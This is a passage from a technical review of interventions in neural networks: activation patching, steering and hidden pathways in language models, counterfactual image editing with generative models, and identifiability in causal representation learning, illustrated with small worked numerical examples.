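The theorem concerns only exact equality. Adding 0.000001 to one entry of an activation would almost certainly also give an activation that no prompt produces, though it would hardly affect the output. The SipIt test is more informative, because the nearest prompt it found produces different behavior from steering. But the test covered only prompts of the original length, and Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a steered activation can come to that of some other prompt. Their theorem also doesn't cover rounded activations, although the test gave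 the same result on a model rounded to 4 bits.

Reachability also depends on what counts as an input. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) allow any vectors as input, including those that don't stand for tokens. Each block of a modern transformer adds to its input a correction computed from a normalised copy of that input, which keeps the correction bounded. In one dimension, suppose the correction always lies between −3 and 3 and we want an output of 7. An input of 4 gives at most 7 and an input of 10 gives at least 7, so by continuity some input from 4 to 10 gives exactly 7. Jiang and Haghtalab use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to extend this argument to any number of dimensions.

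Under this definition, every state of a layer corresponds to some input, including steered and patched states. Jiang and Haghtalab demonstrated this by finding input vectors that made GPT-2's last layer produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, published long after the model was trained. But nobody could type those vectors as text, and they say that their theorems do not directly apply to prompts.

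### Mixing two natural activations

Because exact reachability is so strict, we can instead ask whether an edited activation stays in the region that natural activations occupy. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that patching can produce an activation outside this region even when both original activations are natural.

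Suppose that the region is a disc of radius r, and measure positions from its centre. The source activation is (r, 0) and the target is (0, r), both on the edge of the disc. Patching the first coordinate from the source into the target gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

√(r² + r²) = √2 · r ≈ 1.41r,

so the patched point is outside.

Most other shapes have the same problem. A region that no patch can leave must contain every combination of the values its coordinates take separately, because we can build any combination by patching one coordinate at a time. The only such convex regions are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Natural activations would fill such a box only if the value of one coordinate never limited the others. This condition would fail for grey hair and wrinkles, for example, if very grey hair never occurred without some wrinkles. The proof shows that some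 patches leave the region, but patching between two activations near the centre of the disc still gives a point inside it.

Grant and colleagues then measured how far three common methods move the activations of language models:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two average activations.
- A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from a small number of learned directions.
- Boundless DAS is a version of distributed alignment search.

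The earth mover's distance is the average distance that points in one set must travel to turn it into another set. By this measure, all three methods produced activations that were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was. The sparse autoencoder did this just by reconstructing activations, before any edits to their content.

### When does leaving the natural region matter?

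Grant and colleagues call such a departure *divergence* and distinguish harmless from pernicious cases. Divergence is harmless to many claims when it doesn't affect later layers. For instance, if the next layer uses only the sum of two entries, adding 2 to one and subtracting 2 from the other doesn't change that layer's output.

Pernicious divergence activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that natural inputs don't activate. Grant and colleagues build a small network whose state is a list of four numbers. Three hidden units take this state as input, and the network outputs "A" if any of them is active. The natural A states are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates the first unit, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates the second. The natural B states, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), activate none. The third unit becomes active only when the first two numbers add up to more than the last two,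 which never happens in a natural state.

The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now answers "A", as intended. But the only active unit is the third, which plays no part in recognising natural A states.

Other effects of an edit may appear only when the context changes. An extended version of the network has a third answer, "C", and a separate context signal. The edited state gives "C" once the signal exceeds 0.75, but natural states never give "C" when the signal is below 1. A researcher who tested the edit only with signals of 0.75 or less would miss this difference.

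Grant and colleagues stress that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. This edit supports the claim that the vector can make the network answer "A", but not a claim about how the network normally distinguishes A from B.

### The subspace illusion

Hidden pathways can also mislead a search for the direction that stores a variable. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate this with a network that copies its input. For an input x, the hidden state is (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output does not depend on h₁, and h₂ is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0, so x reaches the output only through h₃.

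If we run the network on x = 1 and patch in the value from x = 5 only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines h₁ and h₂, the state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces this output by transferring the difference between the inputs from h₁, which has no effect on the output, to h₂, which does. h₃ still holds the old value, so we have not found where the network stores x, although the output makes it look as though we have.

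Every natural state has the form (x, 0, x), so no input produces (3, 2, 1). Patching h₃ alone gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either. We therefore can't distinguish the misleading patch from the faithful one by checking whether any input produces the patched state.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small when it had to complete a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. They used alignment search to find a direction that encodes which name comes first. One search covered the hidden activations of an MLP layer, a block that processes each token separately. Another covered the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

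| What the patch replaces | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part is what the relevant later computation ignores, so removing it should make little difference. This is true in the residual stream, but in the MLP layer, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect. Patching the whole MLP activation even strengthens the correct answer slightly.

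In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term "illusion". They apply the same test to h₃ in the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the disconnected part of h₃'s direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full change, so the test rejects the faithful direction.

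This result depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, which restores the whole effect, contrary to Wu and colleagues' claim that rescaling would make the loss even larger. The state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. But the misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, because removing its disconnected part leaves a multiple of the same vector. The test cannot separate the two directions in a network with a single output. The MLP layer in GPT-2 has 768 outputs, so the test can be informative there.

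Wu and colleagues also argue that natural activations often vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction may partly point along them. They see this as a fact about the geometry of representations. They consider the GPT-2 evidence weak because patches in the MLP layer changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, compared with about 85% in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so a single one can matter without changing the answer by itself. The low rate weakens the case that the search found anything useful, but it doesn't explain why a direction has a large effect when the whole layer has none.

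### Planting hidden pathways

In an ordinary network, nobody knows for certain whether a successful edit used a hidden pathway, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways. They ran about 1.4 million interventions in 928 configurations, using GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that", and another was to choose "is" or "are".

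Each configuration with a planted pathway had 24 extra units that stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the model's ordinary answers did not change. An unusual activation could switch these units on. Liu and Chen counted an edit as a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the desired answer but the answer flipped once they disabled the planted units.

Liu and Chen first tested whether distance from the natural activations, measured at the site of the edit, could identify wrong-mechanism successes. They scored each measure by the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural activation and distance from the local natural region scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that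 a small, ordinary-looking change can trigger a planted pathway, whereas changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one.

Their alternative looks at what happens after the edit. It reruns the model while keeping each later neuron within the range seen in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 for three kinds of pathway that push individual neurons outside their usual range. Some of that success is by construction, because when the planted units are new and normally inactive, the test switches them off, which is almost how Liu and Chen defined a wrong-mechanism success.

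A fourth kind of pathway spreads its signal over 128 existing neurons and keeps each within its usual range, so that only the combination is unusual. The test scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on this kind of pathway in the three larger models. Moving the later activations towards nearby natural ones before applying the ranges raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most of these cases, but the score on Qwen's pronoun task was 0.48, no better than guessing.

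Alignment search readily found the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained the search on the pronoun task, using models with one of the first three kinds of pathway, 81 to 100% of its successes depended mainly on the planted units. High interchange intervention accuracy is therefore poor evidence about a model's own mechanism if the search can find an easier pathway.

Results were more reassuring in the four unmodified models, where at most 0.8% of any model's successful edits by standard methods relied heavily on neurons outside their usual range. Liu and Chen also ran a restricted search, which excluded the direction found by the ordinary search and the main directions in which natural activations vary. In Pythia-6.9B, with one main direction excluded, none of this search's 2,232 successes relied heavily on such neurons. On Qwen's "is" or "are" task, 49 of 154 did (about 30%). Liu and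 Chen treat these only as candidates for wrong-mechanism successes, because nobody knows the true mechanism and later layers may react to the test itself.

The low rates rule out only some hidden pathways. In models with planted pathways, the same criterion detected 80 to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that used the first three kinds of pathway, but at most 2.6% of those that used unusual combinations. Such combinations could therefore be common in unmodified models and barely raise these rates.

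### Keeping edits close to natural activations

Researchers can also try to prevent divergence while searching for an edit. Grant and colleagues add a penalty to alignment search that pulls each edited activation towards an average of natural activations for which the algorithm's variables have the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In an artificial classification task, a version of the penalty cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the directions found with it transferred better to classes outside the training set.

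But an average of natural activations is not necessarily natural. In the network with A and B states, the average of the two A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which activates no unit, so the network doesn't output "A". Grant and colleagues acknowledge that reducing divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate them.

Liu and Chen instead penalise unnatural activity in later layers. On GPT-2's pronoun task, nearly all of the alignment search's successes had depended mainly on planted pathways of the first three kinds. The penalty cut that share to under 5%, and the search's success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty helped much less when the search could not use the model's main directions. In that case the search succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes still depended on the planted pathways.

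### A natural activation can belong to the wrong counterfactual

Even if an edit produces a natural activation, we may have answered a different question from the one we asked. Suppose that one layer of the age-estimating network stores greyness and wrinkles separately. For the forty-year-old who went grey early, the layer holds (5, 4). We edit this to (6, 7), which raises the estimate to 65. The edited activation would pass any test for naturalness, because a real photograph could produce it.

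But a 65-year-old with that photograph would have noise values of −0.5 for hair and 0.5 for skin, whereas this person's noise values would produce the photograph (7.5, 6.5), as we saw earlier. Both states are natural, so we need to know the person's own noise values to choose between them.

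## When does editing a latent code and decoding it give a counterfactual of the input?

Decoding an edited code gives a counterfactual of the input if the result shows the same unit after one stated change, with all the effects of that change and no other differences. This requires five conditions:

- The edited coordinate matches one latent factor, such as age.
- The system models how the factors cause one another, so that a change in age can also change the hair.
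- The system infers the unit's noise from the input and keeps it.
- The decoder reproduces the input when nobody edits the code.
- The antecedent names one definite change.

A tiny example is enough to see each condition fail. Let A be a person's age and H the greyness of their hair, in arbitrary units, with

H = 0.5A + U,

where U covers everything else that affects the hair and averages zero in the population. The "image" consists of two numbers, A + H and A − H. We observe the image (5, −1). Half the sum of the two numbers gives A = 2, half their difference gives H = 3, and the equation for greyness then gives U = 2. Had A been 4, H would have been 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4, and the image would have been (8, 0).

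### Freezing the other factors

A *latent traversal* changes one coordinate of a code, usually in steps, while holding the others fixed, and decodes the result. If the code is (A, H), the observed image has the code (2, 3). Changing A to 4 gives the code (4, 3), which decodes to the image (7, 1). This differs from the (8, 0) we just worked out.

| What we do | A | H | Value of U that fits | Image |
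|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 3 | 2 | (5, −1) |
| Set A to 4 and keep U | 4 | 4 | 2 | (8, 0) |
| Set A to 4 and keep H | 4 | 3 | 1 | (7, 1) |
| Set A to 4 and draw a new U (average result) | 4 | 2 | 0 | (6, 2) |

The last three images could all show somebody with A = 4, so we can't choose between them by testing for realism. Only (8, 0) shows what ageing alone would have done to this person. The bottom row is an answer to the interventional question, because a new U amounts to a new person.

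The traversal's image, (7, 1), is nevertheless a correct counterfactual for the joint antecedent "had A been 4 and H been 3". This antecedent replaces the equations for both age and greyness, as if the person had grown older and dyed their hair to keep its colour. It can be the right antecedent to use, for example when checking whether an age estimator relies on anything besides hair, because the hair should then stay the same.

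The joint question is also easier to answer. Once we have set both factors, the image no longer depends on the causal relation between them (the 0.5 in the equation) or on U, the noise in the hair equation, so we don't need to know either. But it is a mistake to present (7, 1) as what the person would have looked like if they had been older.

### When the coordinate mixes factors

Suppose that a network's code is the pair (A + H, A − H), where A is age and H is hair greyness, and that a researcher labels the first coordinate "age" because it rises with age. Adding 2 to that coordinate changes the code from (5, −1) to (7, −1), which corresponds to A = 3 and H = 4. The person has aged by one unit instead of two, and their hair has become a full unit greyer, although one unit of ageing causes only half a unit of greyness. The counterfactual "had A been 3" would have given (6.5, −0.5). The edit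 instead gives the counterfactual "had A been 3 and H been 4", which the researcher did not intend.

Even when one coordinate is exactly age, the result of editing it can depend on what the rest of the code represents. We could encode the observed person as (A, U) = (2, 2) and have the decoder compute the greyness. Changing A to 4 then gives (8, 0), the full counterfactual, because we now hold the noise fixed. The codes (A, H), (A, U) and (A + H, A − H) all reproduce (5, −1) perfectly, so we can't tell from reconstruction which one we have.

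Researchers often look for a direction in the code instead of a single coordinate, and how they find it matters just as much. In the code (A, H), a classifier that separates old from young perfectly has its boundary at a constant value of A. Moving perpendicular to this boundary, as Denton and colleagues did with their "Young" direction, changes only A and gives the image (7, 1). Another common method is to subtract the average code of younger people from that of older people. Average greyness rises from 1 to 2 between A = 2 and A = 4, so the difference is (2, 1). Adding this to the code (2, 3) gives the code (4, 4), which decodes to the image (8, 0).

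The subtraction gives the right answer here only because greyness is linear in age and U is additive and independent of age. It would give the wrong answer for a change to the hair. If A and U are normally distributed with variances 4 and 1, people whose hair is one unit greyer are on average one unit older. Adding that difference would make the person one unit older, but dyeing their hair grey would not change their age.

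*Counterfactual Image Editing* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) describes the same problem in a set of face photographs where most of the older people are men and most of the younger ones are women. Age doesn't cause gender, but the two are correlated in the data, so a naive edit that makes a woman older may also turn her into a man. The paper adds that existing methods could not determine how much hair colour should change with age. Solving either problem requires a causal model, because correlations alone don't show which features a change in age should affect.

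### Keeping the person and naming the change

In a real photograph, the noise has two parts. One belongs to the modelled factors, like U in the equation for greyness. The other belongs to the image and covers whatever those factors leave out, such as the lighting, the background and the shape of the face. A system can keep one part and lose the other. If it gets the greyness right but changes the background, the result is not a counterfactual of this photograph, though the hair may still be right.

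Decoder errors can also look like effects of the edit. Suppose a decoder reproduces the input (5, −1) as (5.3, −0.8) and decodes the edited code as (8.3, 0.2). Comparing the decoded counterfactual with the original input would attribute a change of 3.3 in the first number to ageing, when ageing accounts for only 3. Decoding the unedited code reveals this error. But accurate reconstruction is not evidence that the other conditions hold, because a system that returned its input regardless of the edit would also pass this test perfectly.

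The antecedent "had this person been older" leaves open how much older. Increasing A by δ changes the observed image to (5 + 1.5δ, −1 + 0.5δ), so each δ gives a different counterfactual. Switching a label from "young" to "not young" has the same problem as setting total cholesterol to medium, because it doesn't fix the underlying value. Vishnubhatla and colleagues avoid this in their work on brain scans by specifying the new volume of the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities at the brain's centre.

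An edit described by one word sometimes changes several attributes. In *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025) edit smiles by setting two labels, "Smiling" and "Mouth Open", to the same new value, because smiling tends to open the mouth. Strictly, the result is a counterfactual for "had this person been smiling with an open mouth", which is narrower than "had this person been smiling" because some people smile with their mouths closed.

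### Early edits and the missing abduction step

Many early edits used generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN trains a generator to turn random codes into pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Researchers then looked for directions in the space of codes that correlated with age, smiling or some other label. Pan and Bareinboim say this work focused on one label at a time and ignored the causal relations among the features.

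Moving a latent code along a direction, such as one for age, may change more than one factor, and the edit includes no model of what the intended factor causes. A step of a given size along that direction often does not correspond to a fixed number of years. If the generator made the input picture from a recorded code, decoding that code unedited returns the same picture. For a real photograph, a suitable code has to be found, usually with an encoder, and decoding it reproduces the photograph only approximately.

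Some researchers built a causal graph into the generator so they could intervene on one attribute and have others change as a result. Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, point out that these systems lacked a practical way to perform abduction and so could not produce counterfactuals. One extension for explaining image classifiers drew new noise for every attribute downstream of the intervention. In our example, setting A to 4 would then give a greyness that averages 2, whereas keeping this person's own noise gives 4.

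### Deep structural causal models

Pawlowski and colleagues' deep structural causal model replaces the equations of an SCM with neural networks that make abduction possible. The researcher supplies the causal graph and a set of labelled images, and the networks learn the equations. In our example, the labels would be A and H, and the graph would have arrows from A to H and from both to the image.

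For a single number such as greyness, they use a normalising flow, a network that computes an invertible function. The network turns age and noise into greyness, and running it backwards recovers the noise, just as we computed U = 3 − 1 = 2. An image has so many pixels that a fully invertible network would need a lot of computation, so they split the image's noise into two parts. An encoder estimates a short code z for the large-scale structure, and a simple invertible step then recovers the remaining pixel-level detail exactly.

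In the version that Pawlowski and colleagues tested, this gives a short formula for the counterfactual image x̃:

x̃ = x + [μ(z; new attributes) − μ(z; old attributes)],

where x is the original image and μ is the decoder's output. The formula adds only the difference between two decoded pictures, so an error that appears in both cancels. The inaccurate decoder from before gives (8.3, 0.2) − (5.3, −0.8) = (3, 1), and adding this to (5, −1) gives exactly (8, 0). If the attributes stay the same, the difference is zero and the formula returns the original image.

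By construction, a deep structural causal model reproduces the input, passes the intervention on to its modelled effects, and keeps the noise it inferred. The antecedent is as definite as the labels, and a label such as thickness can take an exact value. The researcher must assume that the graph is right, that the labels measure the intended factors, and that no unobserved cause influences two of the variables at once. The researcher must also assume that the learned equations pair noise with outcomes correctly, and Pawlowski and colleagues acknowledge that the data may not determine this pairing.

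Their experiment with handwritten digits shows how much the graph matters. They made thicker digits brighter by the rule

brightness = 191 × σ(0.5ε + 2t − 5) + 64,

where t is the thickness of the stroke, ε is noise and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. With ε = 0, a digit of average thickness (2.5) has a brightness of about 160, and increasing its thickness by 2 raises this to about 252.

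Because Pawlowski and colleagues had written the rule, they could compute the true counterfactual for that increase and compare it with the output of three models. The model with the full graph had an average error of 17.6 brightness levels per pixel. A second model had arrows from thickness and brightness to the image but none between the two, and its error was 31.8. It made the strokes thicker at constant brightness, which is the frozen edit. A third model, with no arrows, left the image unchanged and had an error of 41.6.

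Later versions used encoders and decoders with several layers of codes to produce images at higher resolution. According to *Positional Segmentor-Guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Spatially Localized Image Synthesis* (2026), ordinary training can leave such a system ignoring the new attributes. In the two-number example, if the code meant to hold only the noise stores the whole image (5, −1), including the age, the decoder can reproduce every training picture without using A, and setting A to 4 then changes nothing. The usual remedy is to train the system further on counterfactual images so that they show the requested values.

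Methods also now depend a little less on complete labels. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) uses a model to predict missing labels from the image. Abduction then uses those predictions as part of its evidence, so an error in the estimated age would also distort the inferred noise.

### Diffusion models as causal mechanisms

Designers build a diffusion model by adding random noise to each training picture in many small steps until nothing recognisable remains, then training a network to undo the steps. A deterministic version called DDIM can turn a photograph into a particular array of noise, called a noise map, and turn the map back into the photograph.

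Sanchez and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation*, treat the noise map as the image's exogenous variable. For abduction, they convert the image to its noise map. For prediction, they convert the map back to an image, using a classifier to steer each step towards the new label, such as a different digit. They assume a known causal model, labels for every variable, and images that contain enough information to recover their causes. Their experiments had only two variables, the class and the image, so there were no relations among factors to model.

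The inversion in this system doesn't use the original label, so the noise map must encode the class along with everything else needed to reproduce the picture. Rasal and colleagues instead give the network the original attributes during inversion, so the noise map needs to hold only what those attributes leave unexplained. This is closer to Pearl's abduction, where we also needed to know A = 2 to work out that U = 2. They also add a semantic code, a short vector produced by an encoder. This code stays fixed throughout generation and helps preserve features such as facial structure.

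With a perfect noise-removing network, their round trip returns the original exactly. In practice, diffusion models tend to ignore the attributes, and engineers compensate with *guidance*. At each step, the network estimates the noise once with the new attributes and once without, and guidance exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = e₀ + ω(e₁ − e₀),

where e₀ is the estimate without the attributes, e₁ is the estimate with them, and ω sets the strength. If e₀ = 0.2, e₁ = 0.5 and ω = 2, the guided estimate is 0.8, which is further from e₀ than either estimate alone would suggest.

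Guidance makes the requested change more visible but makes reconstruction less accurate. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) explains that guidance affects only the prediction step, so decoding no longer reverses the process that produced the noise map. On faces, guidance of strength 2 raised the reconstruction error of Rasal and colleagues' semantic system from 0.007 to 0.130 with no edit. Rasal and colleagues reduce this error by tuning part of the guidance separately for each photograph. It remains awkward that the guidance strength ω, a software setting, can affect how much the picture changes when the antecedent is the same.

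Their face experiments also show what happens when the graph leaves out relevant attributes. In early trials, changing a smile sometimes removed a person's hair or glasses. To prevent this, they added more causes of the image to the graph, including baldness, hats and lipstick, and held those fixed. This covered the side effects they had noticed, but a correlated feature without a label could still change.

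### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods help meet different conditions, but none guarantees all five. Exact reproduction is the easiest to guarantee. Wu (2025), in *The Causal Round Trip*, argues that standard diffusion models lose information during inversion, and replaces their steps with exactly invertible ones, which removes the reconstruction error. But codes that reconstruct an input perfectly can still give quite different results when edited, as the three codes for (5, −1) showed.

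De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, add a rule for choosing the noise. Their network learns a flow, a smooth, reversible movement that carries each noise value to an image. Many flows produce the same distribution of images, so they choose the optimal transport, the flow that moves the noise the smallest total squared distance. For a single number such as greyness, this preserves people's ranks from one age to another, as Alice's additive model did from one dose to another. They prove that, under further assumptions, this rule makes the counterfactual identifiable.

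Training must also keep U independent of A, as the causal model requires. Matching noise values to images of people of all ages at once would give older people systematically different noise. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues therefore match noise to images separately for each setting of the attributes. By design, their method keeps the noise and reproduces the input, up to numerical error. It still takes the graph and the labels as given. Computing the optimal transport for large images also remains difficult, so their chest X-ray system only approximates it.

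Another approach starts with a large pretrained text-to-image model. Pan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Image Editing with Disentangled Causal Latent Space*, observe that text-guided edits often look good but ignore how features affect one another. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) addresses this by attaching a causal model of the attributes to a pretrained diffusion model. The causal model computes that a person with A = 4 should have H = 4, and the diffusion model generates a face with those values. The attributes in the image then follow from a stated antecedent and graph, but only if the diffusion model renders them accurately.

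Someone must still provide the causal graph. In *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026), a vision-language model takes an image and its caption, lists concepts such as age and hair colour with their effects, and proposes interventions for a diffusion model to render. This saves the researcher work, but the causal relations are only as reliable as the model's proposal. *FlexCausal* (2026) learns causally related latent factors and penalises codes that violate the learned relations during training. This encourages consistency with the learned causal model, which could be wrong.

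In *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*, Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023) separate methods that start with labelled factors from those that must discover the factors. Most of the systems above start with labels. They meet the first condition by assuming that the label "Young" records what we mean by age.

Vishnubhatla and colleagues question whether pretrained models perform abduction at all. They distinguish abduction, which finds the noise of a particular SCM, from *inversion*, which finds any code from which a generator approximately reproduces the image. The two coincide if the generator was trained as that SCM's equation for the image. If it was trained on other data for other purposes, there is no reason for the recovered code to be the image's noise. Systems trained as causal models also differ in what they recover. One method returns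 a single vector, another returns a noise map, and Rasal and colleagues' full system returns a noise map, a semantic code and a set of guidance settings.

Their alternative doesn't use an image code. A causal model still infers the noise behind the attributes and computes their new values. A pretrained flow model then predicts, at each step, how the picture should move under the old attributes and under the new ones, and the method shifts the picture by the difference. This resembles the formula of Pawlowski and colleagues, but it adds many small differences instead of one. If the attributes don't change, the difference is zero at every step and the picture stays the same.

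Starting from the original picture helps to preserve the person, but there is no explicit image noise to keep, and the edit may make only part of the requested change. In the brain scans, this method produced 47% of the requested change in ventricle volume, compared with 82% for inversion with the same model. If an edit of our example stopped halfway between (5, −1) and (8, 0), it would give (6.5, −0.5), the correct counterfactual for A = 3. Someone who had asked for A = 4 could detect the error only by measuring the age in the finished picture.

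## Can data determine the latent variables and the counterfactual?

A collection of photographs, however large, determines neither the latent variables nor the counterfactual. Experiments that intervene on the latent variables can reveal them, except for their names and scales. But even with perfect labels and the correct causal graph, many counterfactual images remain compatible with the data, and choosing one requires an assumption about the noise.

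### Why photographs alone do not reveal the factors

In the two-number image from the previous section, age A and greyness H appear as (A + H, A − H), with H = 0.5A + U. Suppose again that A and U are independent and normally distributed with variances 4 and 1, and measure A from the population's average. Then W = 0.5A − U is independent of H, and adding the two equations gives

A = H + W.

A model in which greyness causes age therefore produces the same images as the model in which age causes greyness. The observed person has A = 2 and H = 3. Under the reversed model, their hair would stay the same if A were 4, because age does not affect it. The counterfactual image would be (7, 1), whereas the original model gives (8, 0).

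This ambiguity exists even when every photograph is labeled with the correct values of A and H. Without labels, there are more ambiguities. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* that a code could contain the noise instead of the factors. One such code is (A, U), whose coordinates are independent and have no causal arrows between them.

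Observational data can't single out that code either. A/2 and U are independent standard normal variables, and rotating such a pair by any angle gives another independent pair with the same distribution. A rotation by 45° gives H/√2 and W/√2, while a rotation by 30° gives two mixtures we have no name for. A decoder that first undoes the rotation produces the same images in every case. The same problem arises with other distributions, because a flexible network can first convert them into normal ones.

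### What interventions add

Causal representation learning is the attempt to recover latent factors and their causal relations from data such as images. One approach uses several datasets, each collected under a different intervention on the factors. A *perfect* intervention cuts a factor off from its causes and gives it a new distribution. An *imperfect* intervention changes a factor's equation but leaves the factor dependent on its causes.

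Suppose a second collection of photographs comes from a population in which something has raised the average of A by 2 and left the other equations unchanged. An image of a person of age A is then exp((A − 1)/2) times as common in the second collection as in the first, which is 1.65 times for A = 2 and 4.48 times for A = 4. All images with the same ratio show people of the same age, whatever their hair looks like, so we can determine age from the ratio without any labels. We don't need to know how the factors turn into pixels, because that process is the same in both collections and cancels out of the ratio.

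Greyness is harder to determine because age causes it. A perfect intervention on greyness replaces P(H | A) with a new distribution q(H), and the ratio q(H)/P(H | A) depends on age as well as greyness. But if two collections come from different perfect interventions on greyness, with distributions q and q′, the ratio q(H)/q′(H) depends only on greyness.

von Kügelgen and colleagues use ratios of this kind to prove two theorems. With two latent factors, observational data and one perfect intervention on each factor are enough, barring an unlikely coincidence between the original and the new distributions. With any number of factors, two different perfect interventions on each are enough, and observational data are unnecessary. Five factors would need ten datasets. The researcher must know which datasets form a pair, but not which factor each pair targets.

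Both theorems allow equations of any form, but they assume that

- an image determines the values of its factors, and the map between them is smooth;
- the researcher knows how many factors there are;
- each intervention changes the equation of one factor only;
- the distributions being compared differ throughout the factor's range;
- the factors have no independences except those that the causal graph implies, a condition called faithfulness.

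Each coordinate of the resulting code is an invertible function of one true factor, but the functions and the order of the coordinates remain unknown. The causal graph is correct once we match the coordinates to the factors. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also prove that no interventional data can remove the remaining ambiguity.

Stronger assumptions reduce the number of experiments needed. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the factors obey linear equations with normal noise, although the map from factors to image can be nonlinear. Observational data and one perfect intervention per factor are then enough to learn a representation in which each coordinate is a fixed multiple of the corresponding factor.

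Imperfect interventions are much less informative in this setting. If they do more than change a factor's noise, they determine which factors directly or indirectly cause which others, but not the factors themselves. Interventions that change only the noise are even less informative. For example, a dye that made everyone's hair greyer by the same amount would only shift U, and the code (A, U) would explain the new photographs as well as (A, H) does.

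*Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) turns the same idea into an algorithm. The *score* is the gradient of a log probability density. If two datasets come from perfect interventions on the same factor, their scores differ only in that factor's coordinate. The algorithm searches for an encoder that makes the score differences as sparse as possible while still allowing a decoder to reconstruct the input. It needs observational data and two perfect interventions per factor, or one if the map from factors to observations is linear. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) proves that researchers need not know which datasets share a target, and that observational data make the faithfulness assumption unnecessary.

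| Work | Equations among factors | Map from factors to observations | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, two factors | any | any smooth invertible map | observational, plus one perfect intervention per factor |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, any number | any | any smooth invertible map | two perfect interventions per factor, in known pairs |
| Buchholz and colleagues | linear, normal noise | any smooth invertible map | observational, plus one perfect intervention per factor |
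| Varici and colleagues, linear map | any | linear | observational, plus one perfect intervention per factor |
| Varici and colleagues, general map | any | any smooth invertible map | observational, plus two perfect interventions per factor |

von Kügelgen and colleagues tested their two-factor theorem on simulated data, using 50 different data-generating processes. The model with the correct graph and intervention targets usually fitted new data best, and it was the only one to recover the factors approximately. But the observations in this test were pairs of numbers, which is a long way from photographs.

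Collecting suitable data is a bigger obstacle. Biologists can switch off genes and engineers can set the joints of a robot arm, but nobody can assign ages to people at random. The theorems also require a photograph to determine a person's exact age, which it doesn't. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes recovering groups of factors as a weaker but often more realistic aim. If grey hair and wrinkles formed one group, we could transfer both from one image to another, but we could not edit the hair alone.

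### Pairs taken before and after an intervention

Pairs of images can replace many of these datasets. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under mild assumptions, pairs of observations taken before and after random, unknown interventions determine the factors and their causal graph without labels. Its method recovered both from simple images, including simulated pictures of a robot manipulating objects.

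In our example, suppose the observed person dyes their hair from H = 3 to H = 5. Their image changes from (5, −1) to (7, −3), a difference of (2, −2). Any two images that differ only in hair colour differ along this direction, whoever is in the picture, so we can learn from these pairs how greyness changes an image. If A instead rose from 2 to 4 and the noise stayed the same, the pair would be (5, −1) and (8, 0), and the second image would be the counterfactual itself.

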